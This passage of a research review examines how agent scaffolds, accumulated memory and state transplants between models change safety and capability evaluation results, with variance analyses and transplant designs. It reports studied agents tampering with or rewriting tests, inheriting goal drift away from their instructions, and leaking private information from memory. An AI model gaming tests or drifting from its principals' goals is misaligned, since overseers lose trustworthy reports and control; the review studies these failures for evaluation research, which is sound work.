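Gringras traced part of the damage to how the map-reduce scaffold splits questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but when the model split a question into sub-questions, it usually left out the answer options. In 150 recorded runs, markers of answer options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step and in 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. The workers therefore answered open-ended questions, and the final call, which did see the options, had to turn their answers into a choice.

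Question format affects safety scores even without such a scaffold. Gringras gave five models matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended scores were 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 4.8 higher on BBQ. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a judge model marked the others. The format change alone doesn't explain why map-reduce lowered scores on TruthfulQA and BBQ, since open-ended questions scored higher on both. Open-ended questions may lower scores only when workers see fragments of a question and another call has to match their answers to options the workers never saw.

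Restoring the options gives more direct evidence. In this variant, every worker received the answer options and an instruction to consider them. Five models each answered 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
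| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Question format mediates this scaffold effect. A model that answers directly always sees the options, so the variant combines the map-reduce scaffold with the question format of the direct configuration. Comparing the two gives the natural direct effect of the scaffold. Map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16 points in total, but by only 1.5 points when the options were restored, so the change in format accounted for 14.5 points. For GPT-5.2, it accounted for 6 of the 15 points lost. The added instruction may explain some of the recovery, and the estimate for GPT-5.2 is imprecise, with an interval of 4% to 67% for the share of the loss due to format.

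Two smaller comparisons support this explanation. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, a map-reduce chain whose workers saw the original question lost 4 points, while Gringras's version lost 28. Asking models to reason at length without splitting the question changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, so the extra reasoning probably did not cause the losses.

The variant that restored the options did not cover the sycophancy benchmark, so it cannot explain those results. Gringras found that Opus repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions in half of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama did so in a quarter. When Opus repeated them, 18.7% of its final answers were non-sycophantic, compared with 46.0% when it left them out. For Llama, the rates were 12.4% and 35.8%. This correlation may not be causal, because models may repeat the user's views mostly on questions where they would have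 agreed anyway. Giving Opus's sub-questions to Llama's workers, and Llama's to Opus's workers, would separate the effect of writing the sub-questions from the effect of answering them.

### Studies of capability

Most studies that compare scaffolds measure whether agents complete tasks, not whether they behave safely. Many use public leaderboards, where the design is rarely crossed. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 real software problems on which teams test agents of their own design. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 of these runs with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together:

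log-odds of solving a task = model ability + scaffold ability + pair effect − task difficulty

Across all the runs, the model accounts for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the combination of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. When a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, the data cannot separate their effects, so the split between them depends on the statistical model's prior assumptions.

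Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold has at least two models. The shares became 81% for the model (interval 54–93%), 14% for the scaffold (2–39%) and 5% for the pair (2–14%). These estimates are rough. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, has many more crossed pairs and gives similar shares of 88%, 8% and 4%.

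The pair effect is small on average, but it can matter a lot to a particular team. In the crossed runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with an agent built by the company EPAM, solving 53% of the tasks. With GPT-4o, the same agent solved 26%, while two other scaffolds solved 38% to 39%.

Wang and colleagues tested every combination of five open-weight models and five scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code, on 107 medical tasks with three repeats. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and run-to-run variation for 18%.

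The scaffolds seem to have affected scores largely through whether the agent answered at all. On calculations and patient-history questions, the answer rate for a single model differed by up to 54 points between scaffolds. On questions that the model answered in every scaffold, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons. Those questions may have been the easier ones, though, so this comparison does not cleanly measure the scaffolds' direct effect.

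*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% in a scaffold with separate planning, acting and rating roles. These figures exclude attempts that failed because of a software fault on the provider's side, and counting those as wrong reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. ReAct also had different tools, so the gap reflects the tools as well as the control loop.

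Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Within the Claude family, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the easier questions shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gap was 26, 22 and 28 points. More capable models may therefore depend less on their scaffold only for tasks that have become easy for them.

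*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures the reliability of rankings on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models in more than one scaffold on nine benchmarks. Reliability is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a new sample of tasks would preserve the order. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model and its scaffold together, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models alone, which should also hold in new scaffolds, scored between 0.15 and 0.84. A leaderboard can therefore rank complete systems reliably without reliably showing which model is best.

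Gundlach, Brown and colleagues use the same leaderboard and conclude that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do. However, they held the cost of each run fixed because they wanted to know what buys the most performance for the money. Better models often cost more to run, so cost is a mediator, and holding it fixed removes the part of the model's effect that passes through it.

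### Why the shares differ

| Data | What the shares divide | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras, safety benchmarks | Single answers | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, medical tasks | Average scores | 58% | 12% | 12% |
| Bulut, SWE-bench, all runs | Estimated ability | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Bulut, SWE-bench, crossed runs | Estimated ability | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Estimated ability | 88% | 8% | 4% |

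The largest difference in the table is between the first row and the rest, mostly because the percentages are shares of different totals. Gringras divided up the variance of single answers, and most of that variance comes from differences between questions. Wang and colleagues averaged over questions first, and Bulut estimated the difficulty of each task separately.

We can put Gringras's results on a scale closer to the medical study's with a rough calculation that leaves out the variation between questions and between benchmarks, and counts each component's benchmark-specific effects as part of that component. The model then accounts for about 51% of the remaining variation, the scaffold for 30%, and the specific pairing of the two for 19%. In the medical study, leaving out run-to-run variation gives about 71% for the model, 15% for the scaffold and 15% for the pairing. The scaffold's share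 is larger in the safety study, although the 0.5% figure made it look negligible.

The pair column also measures different things in the two studies. Wang and colleagues repeated each run, which let them separate the interaction between model and scaffold from chance. In Bulut's SWE-bench data, most pairs ran only once, so the pair effect includes chance and unrecorded differences such as a new version of the scaffold. Bulut also excluded two runs whose task files contradicted their reported scores. Including them would have increased the pair variance more than fivefold.

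### Lewontin's objection

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin criticised attempts to divide human traits into shares due to genes and environment, partly because such shares describe only the genes and environments in the sample. If every plant in an experiment grows in the same soil, soil explains none of the variation in height, even if better soil would double the plants' height.

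Lewontin also argued that interacting causes may have no separate contributions to measure. If two people lay bricks for a wall, we can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is nothing comparable to count.

The agent studies support the first objection. Across all five of their models, Wang and colleagues found that changing the model affected scores more than changing the scaffold on every kind of task. When only three of the models were included and everything else stayed the same, the comparison reversed on the patient-history questions, where the variance between scaffolds rose from 0.64 to 1.45 times the variance between models.

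Gringras's result depends just as much on the choice of scaffolds. Without map-reduce, the averages for the other three configurations are within a point of each other, and the scaffold's share would fall from 0.5% to about 0.01%, so a laboratory that hadn't tested map-reduce would have concluded that scaffolds make no difference.

The same problem affects the comparison between Bulut's two SWE-bench estimates. The scaffold's share fell from 38% to 14% mainly because the ten models in the crossed runs differ more from one another. The estimated variance between models rose from 1.66 to 5.11, while the variance between scaffolds fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the variance between models had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold's share in the crossed runs would have been 30%. The crossed estimate is still more trustworthy, but it describes a different group of models, so the fall is not just the correction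 of an error.

In an extreme case, the scaffold can remove the model's influence altogether. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, describe a data-collection benchmark whose scaffold handled retries, duplicates and submission. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then left those decisions to the model and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. Scores for eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. A variance analysis of the original benchmark would have attributed almost none of the variation in scores to the model, though the models differed widely in ability.

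Biologists and philosophers have developed the criticism further. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that one factor may cause more of the variation in a population than another, but argues that analysis of variance measures this poorly. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's own examples for blurring the difference between an effect and a measurable factor. For instance, a difference between two crop varieties does not show which genes produce it. "Map-reduce" likewise only names a variety of scaffold. The measurable factor was the missing answer options, which Gringras found by reading the workers' inputs and tested by putting the options back.

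Variance shares can still help evaluators decide where to test, because that decision really does concern a population of models, scaffolds and tasks. Hardy and colleagues use this formula for the reliability of a model ranking based on t tasks and s scaffolds, where V stands for variance:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t × s)]

Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by t. If models differ mainly in which scaffolds suit them, the term divided by s stays large however many tasks there are. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153, so the money would be better spent on more scaffolds. For rankings across all nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that using about 14 tasks from each would give a reliability of about 0.71 and cost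 $8,144, while the full set would cost more than $47,000.

Lewontin's objection doesn't rule out this use of the shares as long as the scaffolds in the sample resemble the ones people will use. But an evaluator who wants to know how much a repair would help needs the effect in points for the particular model and scaffold. Restoring the answer options to map-reduce gained Opus 14.5 points on BBQ and TruthfulQA, which nobody could have worked out from the scaffold's 0.5% share.

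### Agents that start with empty memory

In all these experiments, agents had no notes from earlier work when they began. Gringras asked each question separately. Wang and colleagues ran each task in a sandbox that hid the other runs, and Starace's agents started each question afresh. The leaderboard analyses have no term for anything an agent carries from one task to the next.

Some of the scaffolds do keep memory within a task, and the design of that memory can matter a great deal. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) swapped memory and reasoning modules in a simulation of delivery work. With GPT-5 mini as the model, replacing a simple log with a more structured store raised hourly profit from 8.54 to 30.67 when the agent used ReAct. The gain was weaker and less consistent with step-by-step reasoning alone. In the medical study, the scaffold mattered most on the patient-history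 questions, where its own share was 25% and its interaction with the model added another 15%. Scaffolds may matter more for agents that have a lot of stored material to search, although the researchers supplied the patient histories and the agents did not write them.

These experiments keep the agent's memory empty, so for an agent that has worked for weeks they measure only the controlled direct effect of a swap, not any effect that comes through accumulated memory. For Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on ImpossibleBench, the direct effect was only 11 points of a total effect of 55. The experiments also miss effects that outlast a scaffold change. Tallam's agent, for example, kept much of its decisive style after its old persona was restored.

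Adding inherited memory to a crossed experiment makes it much larger. Wang and colleagues tested 25 pairs of model and scaffold in 8,025 runs. If each pair had to act on the state written by every pair, there would be 625 combinations, and the same tasks and repeats would take about 200,000 runs. Those runs would still cover only one history behind each pair's state.

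## What happens when one agent's accumulated state is given to another?

In a *state transplant*, an evaluator copies one agent's accumulated state into another agent and observes the recipient. This can show how one model behaves on another model's notes, which testing agents that start with an empty memory cannot. Several research groups did this in 2026. Recipients often behaved much more like the donor, but how much more depended on the models, the task and which part of the state the researchers copied.

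### The transplant procedure

Suppose the company has run two copies of its coding assistant on the same recorded work for six weeks, one with model A and one with model B. A transplant then takes five steps:

1. Freeze both assistants at the same point and save their notes, conversation history and files.
2. Copy the saved states, keeping the originals untouched.
3. Insert B's state into an assistant that runs A, and A's state into one that runs B.
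4. Give each recipient a fixed set of test tasks, with nothing written back, or let it resume live work.
5. Do the same with A on its own state and B on its own state.

| Arm | Actor | Writer of the state | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's control | A | A | Y(A, M(A)) |
| Transplant | A | B | Y(A, M(B)) |
| Reverse transplant | B | A | Y(B, M(A)) |
| Donor's control | B | B | Y(B, M(B)) |

The controls should go through the same saving and reloading as the transplants, because a broken file path or search index could change behaviour by itself. With all four arms, the evaluator can calculate the natural direct and indirect effects.

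Fixed test tasks make it easier to isolate the effect of the transferred state because every agent faces the same tasks. Live work shows whether the effect lasts, but each action changes what happens next, including how other people respond, so the agents may no longer face the same situations.

### Four slots and sixteen cells

The writer and the actor each consist of a model and a scaffold. If each of these four components has an old and a new version, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Some engineers already design agents so that these components can be replaced. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes an architecture that preserves an agent's identity, memory and code while its operators replace the model or the harness.

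Filling all sixteen cells is expensive because each combination of writer's model and scaffold needs its own weeks of history. Testing another actor on a state that already exists costs much less. If the company replaced both the model and the scaffold in the spring and its assistant has since begun to rewrite tests, two sets of cells matter most:

| Held fixed | Varied | Question for the company |
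|---|---|---|
| The current state | The actor's weights and scaffold | Would going back to the old model, the old scaffold or both stop the behaviour today? |
| The current actor | The writer's weights and scaffold | Did the new model or the new scaffold lead to the harmful notes? |

Each set has four cells, and the two sets share one, the assistant as it now runs, so together they need seven. An eighth cell, with the old version in every slot, gives the total effect of the upgrade. The company can test the actors first and build new histories only if it needs to know where the notes came from.

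The two scaffold slots can interact even when the language models stay the same. Many scaffolds search memory with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) replaced an embedding model with a newer version. Accuracy on questions about the stored history rose by 11.9 points when they re-encoded the whole store, but by only 5.0 when half of the entries kept their old encoding. The system raised no error, so an evaluator could easily have blamed the language model for the 6.9-point difference.

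### Exchanging personas and memories

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated social world of fifty persistent agents. The agents had no assigned goal and could post publicly, send private messages and join group workspaces. Each had a fixed persona prompt and wrote its own memory, and all ran the same model, Qwen3.5-122B.

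In a separate world, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They paired it with twenty ordinary agents and, at ten saved checkpoints, tested both mixed combinations: each ordinary persona with the authoritarian agent's memory, and the authoritarian persona with each ordinary agent's memory. Every combination then completed 40 tasks, which yielded 105 measures of personality. The distances below run from 0, the average of the ordinary agents, to 1, the authoritarian agent's most extreme checkpoint:

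| Persona of the actor | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | 0.567 | 0.898 |

The two unmodified kinds of agent differed by 0.711. Giving an ordinary agent the authoritarian memory closed 59% of that gap, and giving it the authoritarian persona closed 53%. Alisch and colleagues describe both as about 60%. The memory moved the agent further than the persona did in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the average difference was only 0.037.

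Each of these percentages measures the effect of changing one component while the other keeps its starting value, so they need not add up to 100%, and here they add up to 112%. Adding the memory covers only another 47% of the gap once the agent has the authoritarian persona, and adding the persona covers another 41% once it has the memory. The split is therefore 59% memory and 41% persona if the memory is added first, or 47% memory and 53% persona if the persona is added first.

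The scale measures how far an agent is from the ordinary average, but not in which direction. If the persona and the memory changed unrelated traits, their separate distances of 0.567 and 0.604 would combine to about 0.83, by the Pythagorean theorem. If they moved the agent in exactly the same direction, the distances would add up to 1.17. The observed distance of 0.898 is between the two, so the apparent overlap may come from the geometry rather than from any interaction between persona and memory.

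The persona and the memory are not independent causes either, because an agent with the authoritarian persona wrote the authoritarian memory. The four-slot design keeps the weights fixed and varies the persona of the agent that writes the memory and the persona of the agent that acts on it. The 59% is therefore mostly an indirect effect of the persona, through the memory written under it, mixed with chance events in that one agent's history.

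The twenty pairs share a single donor, world and model, so they are weak evidence of how other donors would compare. Alisch and colleagues acknowledge that either persona or memory may dominate in some donors. In their results, distances varied more when one persona carried twenty memories (standard deviation 0.075) than when twenty personas carried one memory (0.043), which hints that the choice of memory matters.

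### Transplants in a running world

Alisch and colleagues also exchanged the memory stores and conversation histories of an ordinary agent and an authoritarian agent that had fallen silent, then restarted the world. With the authoritarian agent's state, the ordinary agent took no actions in 24 hours, compared with 49 in its control. The authoritarian agent took only 4 actions with the ordinary agent's state, compared with none in its control. Its written reasoning changed more than its actions did, and all 43 passages were closer in wording to the ordinary agent's control than to its own.

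Swapping the accumulated state of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, changed how others treated them. With Leonard's state, Jacquelynn's account sent 1,148 directed messages, compared with 53 in its control. Leonard's main partner, Mary, stopped writing to Leonard's account and began writing to Jacquelynn's. But the swap did not change the platform's record of who followed whom, so Leonard's account still received Mary's posts and kept answering them. An agent accumulates these follower connections too, but the swap left them out because they were stored outside the agent's memory.

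A state transplant moved an agent's mix of private messages and public posts 93% of the way to the donor's, on average across the exchanged accounts. Exchanging persona prompts instead moved it 13% of the way. Both kinds of transplant moved the number of actions an agent took 54% of the way to the donor's. These averages come from only four state transplants and two persona transplants in a single world.

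Persona appears weaker here than in the 40 tasks, perhaps because the live transplants included the conversation history as well as the notes. A live arm with only the notes would test this. Tallam's agent fits the live result, since it kept much of its decisive style after its old persona returned. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) suggests instead that a history written in a persona may not be enough to sustain it. It describes an identity failure in a persistent agent: "The persona evaporates; the memory of having been the persona remains." Its experiments reconstruct this failure by removing and restoring the persona while the conversation continues.

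### Old habits in a new model

When a company upgrades an agent, it usually changes the model and keeps the persona. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests such upgrades with tasks that span several sessions. In one, the agent buys six compatible products, one per session, within a shared budget. The others involve planning a group's trip and answering a chain of research questions.

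The researchers used three pairs of models: Qwen3.5-4B with Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-4B with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and Qwen3.5-27B with Gemma-4-31B. In each pair, one model worked through the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions, and the other took over with the full history. The controls worked from their own histories throughout, and the researchers scored every arm on the same remaining sessions. For the two Qwen models, the success rates fill all four cells:

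| Task | 4B acts on its own history | 4B acts on 27B's history | 27B acts on 4B's history | 27B acts on its own history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 12.9% | 47.5% | 28.7% | 62.1% |
| Travel planning | 14.4% | 26.1% | 28.5% | 51.8% |
| Web search | 9.4% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 15.9% |

In shopping, the larger model leads by 49.2 points. Replacing the history accounts for about 34 of these points and replacing the actor for about 15, whichever is replaced first, so there is almost no interaction. In travel planning, the same two models show a strong interaction, with better history adding 11.7 points when the small model acts and 23.3 when the large one does.

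Choi and colleagues compared the change in each recipient's score with the gap between the source model's score and the recipient's when each worked on its own. Across the three tasks and six directions of transfer, the correlation was 0.93. A line through the 18 points has a slope of 0.49, so on average a recipient's score moved about halfway to the source's.

Both quantities in the correlation subtract the recipient's own score, so chance errors in that score can produce some correlation even without a real effect. If the score is too low by chance, the recipient seems to gain more and the source seems further ahead. Chance errors are unlikely to explain most of the correlation, since several of the gaps exceed 35 points and the table shows large changes without any subtraction.

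An inherited history might change performance simply because it contains more correct answers or more mistakes. To test this, the researchers kept only the cases in which both histories had the same successes and failures in every earlier session. The correlation was still 0.91, but the shifts were smaller. In shopping, the large model lost 14.5 points instead of 33.4 when given the small model's history, and the small model gained 23.5 instead of 34.6 when given the large model's. Only 45 of the 150 shopping sequences contributed matched cases, and these may be easier or harder than the rest.

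An agent occasionally performs better with a weaker model's history than with its own. DeepSeek solved 52.7% of physics problems with Qwen3.5-4B's history and 44.9% with its own. Most of the gain came from cases where its own history contained an answer that had hit the length limit. The benchmark has only 20 physics sequences, but the result suggests that an agent can also pick up bad behaviour from its own history.

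### The normalised shift

To measure habits, Choi and colleagues counted features such as the length of search queries and how often the model checked the budget. For a source X and a recipient Y, they calculated a *normalised shift*:

π = [v(X→Y) − v(Y)] / [v(X) − v(Y)]

Here v(Y) is the recipient's average on its own history, v(X) is the source's average on its own history, and v(X→Y) is the recipient's average on the source's history. A shift of 0 means the recipient behaves as it would on its own history, and a shift of 1 means it matches the source. The shift is negative if the recipient moves away from the source and greater than 1 if it overshoots.

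In shopping, the small model averages 3.8 words per query with its own history, and the large model averages 8.2. When the small model is given the large model's history, its average rises to about 7.9 words, a shift of 0.94 of the gap between the two. When the large model is given the small model's history, its average falls to about 4.5 words, a shift of 0.85. The history therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference in query length, whichever model acts.

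This formula is the proportion mediated with the recipient as the actor, and it is just as unstable when the two models behave alike. Choi and colleagues therefore leave out features whose averages differ by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, or by 0.04 or less. They also chose features partly because the features distinguished the two Qwen models, so the shifts describe habits that differ between models rather than behaviour in general.

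### Which part of the state has the effect

Choi and colleagues then edited the history before handing it over. Pruning removed the earlier model's reasoning but kept its actions, the results and its final answers. Summarising replaced the record of each session with a short account written by Qwen3.5-27B. Both edits made recipients less like the source, but the effect on success depended on the direction:

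| Average success over the three tasks | Own history | Full inherited history | Pruned | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B takes over from 4B | 43.3% | 23.7% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| 4B takes over from 27B | 12.2% | 28.6% | 12.5% | 14.7% |

The small model lost nearly all of its gain when the reasoning was pruned, although it could still see the larger model's actions and answers. The reasoning may have served as an example to imitate, or it may have contained useful intermediate results. Pruning removes both, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

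Summaries can change behaviour through their format alone. In web search, both Qwen models made roughly 8 to 10 searches per session after receiving a summary, compared with 3 or 4 with their own full histories. The normalised shifts were therefore −3.93 in one direction and 4.04 in the other, though neither model was imitating its source. Giving each model a summary of its own history as a control would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the writer.

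Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, separated the conversation from the files. On SWE-bench Verified, one model began to repair a piece of software and another took over partway through. The edited files always remained, while the conversation passed in full, as a summary or not at all. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven handover points:

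| Actor | Previous model | Actor works alone | Inherits files only | Inherits files and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 72.4% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 79.7% | 67.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.6% | 75.4% | 81.0% |

The weaker model's files lowered Sol's score by 4.0 points, and its conversation lowered it by another 12.2. For Opus, the files had the larger effect, at 6.8 points compared with 3.2 for the conversation. Transplanting only the files would therefore rank the two cases in the opposite order from transplanting only the conversation. The actor was also told different things in each arm, which weakens the comparison. In the files-only arm, a message told it that a previous agent had worked on the task. In the full-conversation arm, it wasn't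 told that the model had changed, so Sol might have treated Luna's conversation as its own.

An agent's written notes can pass on a lesson without the habits behind it. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a study of robot control, several models received GPT-6 Astra's working notes. Gemini 3.8 Flash more than doubled its success rate with them. But the recipients did not pick up Astra's habit of fully closing the gripper on an object it had lifted. Astra always did this, and so had never written it down.

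### Inheriting another model's goal

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues studied a failure closer to a safety problem. An agent manages a simulated investment fund, with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders press it to reduce emissions instead. The drift score depends on where the money is:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that do not) / total money

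The drift score is 0 when all the money follows the instructions and 1 when none does. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, drifted under this pressure. The newer models, all from 2025, kept scores close to 0 for 30 steps when they worked alone.

The researchers then took one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let each newer model continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning adopted the drift and generally made it worse. With extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. In a longer test, with instructions to switch from emissions to profit partway through, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

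Part of the inherited drift came from the portfolio itself. In that longer test, many models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the environmental stocks GPT-4o-mini had bought. The drift score counts those holdings, so it reflects both the conversation's influence and the models' failure to undo earlier trades. Giving each model the same portfolio without the conversation would separate these two effects, as Ganz and colleagues did with code.

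GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the system prompt stated that the budget included stocks already held. Its resistance therefore depended on both its weights and its scaffold, so an evaluator who tested it with one prompt could not assume the same result with another.

A model's own history can have this effect, as well as a weaker model's. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The weights stayed the same and only the scaffold changed. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet with extended reasoning and the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal.

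The models were more resistant in a second environment, where they ordered patients in an emergency room by insurance status. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under the same kind of pressure. A model's resistance in one setting may therefore not predict its resistance in another.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found something similar with a much larger table of writers and actors. They had nine models continue one another's conversations for a single final turn, which gives 81 combinations, including each model on its own conversation. On a test of accumulated instructions, an inherited conversation changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 points. They then divided the changes into two parts:

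change = overall average + influence of the writer + susceptibility of the actor + remainder

Together, these terms explained 70% of the variance in the changes on one benchmark and 74% on the other. A model's influence as a writer was fairly consistent across the two benchmarks (correlation of about 0.6), but its susceptibility as an actor was not (about 0.2). Measured susceptibility also depends on how good the actor's own conversations are, because those are the baseline. GPT-5-nano gained from almost every other writer on the instruction test, perhaps only because its own early turns were poor.

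### The same events, written up by different models

In most transplants, the writer determines both what happened and how the notes describe it. Goyal and Ray separated these by giving two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the same 48 scripted histories. Each model wrote notes on the histories and answered 160 questions per history, from its own notes and from the other model's. They call the model answering the questions the "reader", which corresponds to the actor.

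| Actor | Llama's notes | Qwen's notes | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen | 33.9% | 47.2% | 91% |

Qwen scores 9.6 points higher than Llama when each uses its own notes, entirely because Qwen writes better notes. The two models do equally well on Qwen's notes, and Qwen does worse than Llama on Llama's notes. Qwen reads full transcripts better than Llama does, but the notes left out too much for this to help. Replacing Llama with Qwen and keeping Llama's notes would lower accuracy at first, from 37.6% to 33.9%.

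Goyal and Ray had planned to test whether inherited notes reduce performance, averaged over both directions. The average was close to zero because Qwen lost 13.3 points with Llama's notes while Llama gained 9.9 with Qwen's. When the models had to store facts in a fixed format, changing which model wrote them made almost no difference. The scaffold's format had removed the indirect effect of the weights, though the researchers had designed it around the facts in the test.

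To find where the notes failed, the researchers gave the actor the correct note for each question, and then the original event. About 80% of the lost accuracy came from writing the notes and 6% from retrieving them. In a partial test, rewriting the notes in the new model's style recovered none of the lost accuracy, so the notes were probably missing facts, not just written in an unfamiliar style. The experiment measures recall, so it cannot show whether poor notes would make an agent behave less safely.

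### Where the designs differ and disagree

| Study | What differs between the states | What the design leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Alisch and colleagues | The persona of the writer and its later experience | The writer's persona and chance events in one history |
| Choi and colleagues | The model that handled earlier sessions | Habits and useful information |
| Menon and colleagues | A drifting history or the model's own | The conversation and the inherited portfolio |
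| Goyal and Ray | Only how a model wrote up the same events | Missing facts and any trouble reading another model's notes |

Each of these designs fills only a few of the table's sixteen cells. Alisch and colleagues vary the persona and keep the weights fixed, while Choi and colleagues do the reverse. Menon and colleagues have no arm in which GPT-4o-mini takes over from a model that kept to its goal, so they cannot show whether that model's history would have helped it do the same. Without that cell, they can calculate the indirect effect only with the newer model as the actor.

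Findings conflict most on whether condensed notes pass on behaviour. Choi and colleagues found that full histories transferred habits most strongly and that summaries weakened the transfer. Yet self-written memory alone moved agents' behaviour more than halfway towards that of the authoritarian donor, and Liang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5's own notes led it to tamper with tests, while full transcripts did not.

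A likely reason is the content of the notes. Choi and colleagues had a model summarise each session so that another assistant could continue the task, and such summaries favour facts. Sonnet 5, however, had turned its sessions into a general rule about updating tests, and the authoritarian agent had recorded its experience from its own point of view. An actor can follow a rule or adopt an attitude more easily when a note states it than when it must be inferred from pages of past work. But a habit such as writing long search queries appears only in the full record. A transplant of the company's coding assistant would therefore need to test its notes and its transcripts in separate arms.

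## What does removing, freezing or replacing memory show?

A memory transplant needs a second agent with its own history. An evaluator with only one agent can instead remove its memory, or replace it with something harmless, and see whether its behaviour changes. What the test shows depends on what, if anything, replaces the memory.

Watching an agent over time does not, on its own, show whether accumulating memory makes it riskier. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an agent answer 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, dated from January 2000 to August 2001. The agent's running total of violations, such as leaking private information or making unauthorised promises, kept rising. But it also rose for an agent with no memory, because Enron was heading for collapse and the emails were becoming more frequent and more sensitive.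 The total was higher with memory, but the running totals did not show whether the risk had grown because of the accumulating memory or the changing emails.

### Snapshots and probes

Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore separated building up the memory from testing it:

1. Start an agent with an empty memory and let it process the first n interactions of a recorded stream.
2. Freeze the memory it has built up. This is the snapshot.
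3. Give the agent 40 fixed test requests, or probes, with nothing written back to memory.
4. Give the same probes to a twin that has the same model and settings but no memory.
5. Repeat with a longer part of the stream, adding 200 interactions each time.
6. Shuffle the interactions and repeat, to see whether their order matters.

The probe emails never change, so they cannot be the reason if the agent does worse with 2,000 interactions in memory than with 200.

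A violation counted as memory-induced only if a judge model rated the response with memory unsafe and the twin's response safe, and the unsafe content matched something in the retrieved memory. If V is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, the rate after n interactions is:

q(n) = (probes with V = 1 with memory, V = 0 without it, and a match in memory) / (all probes)

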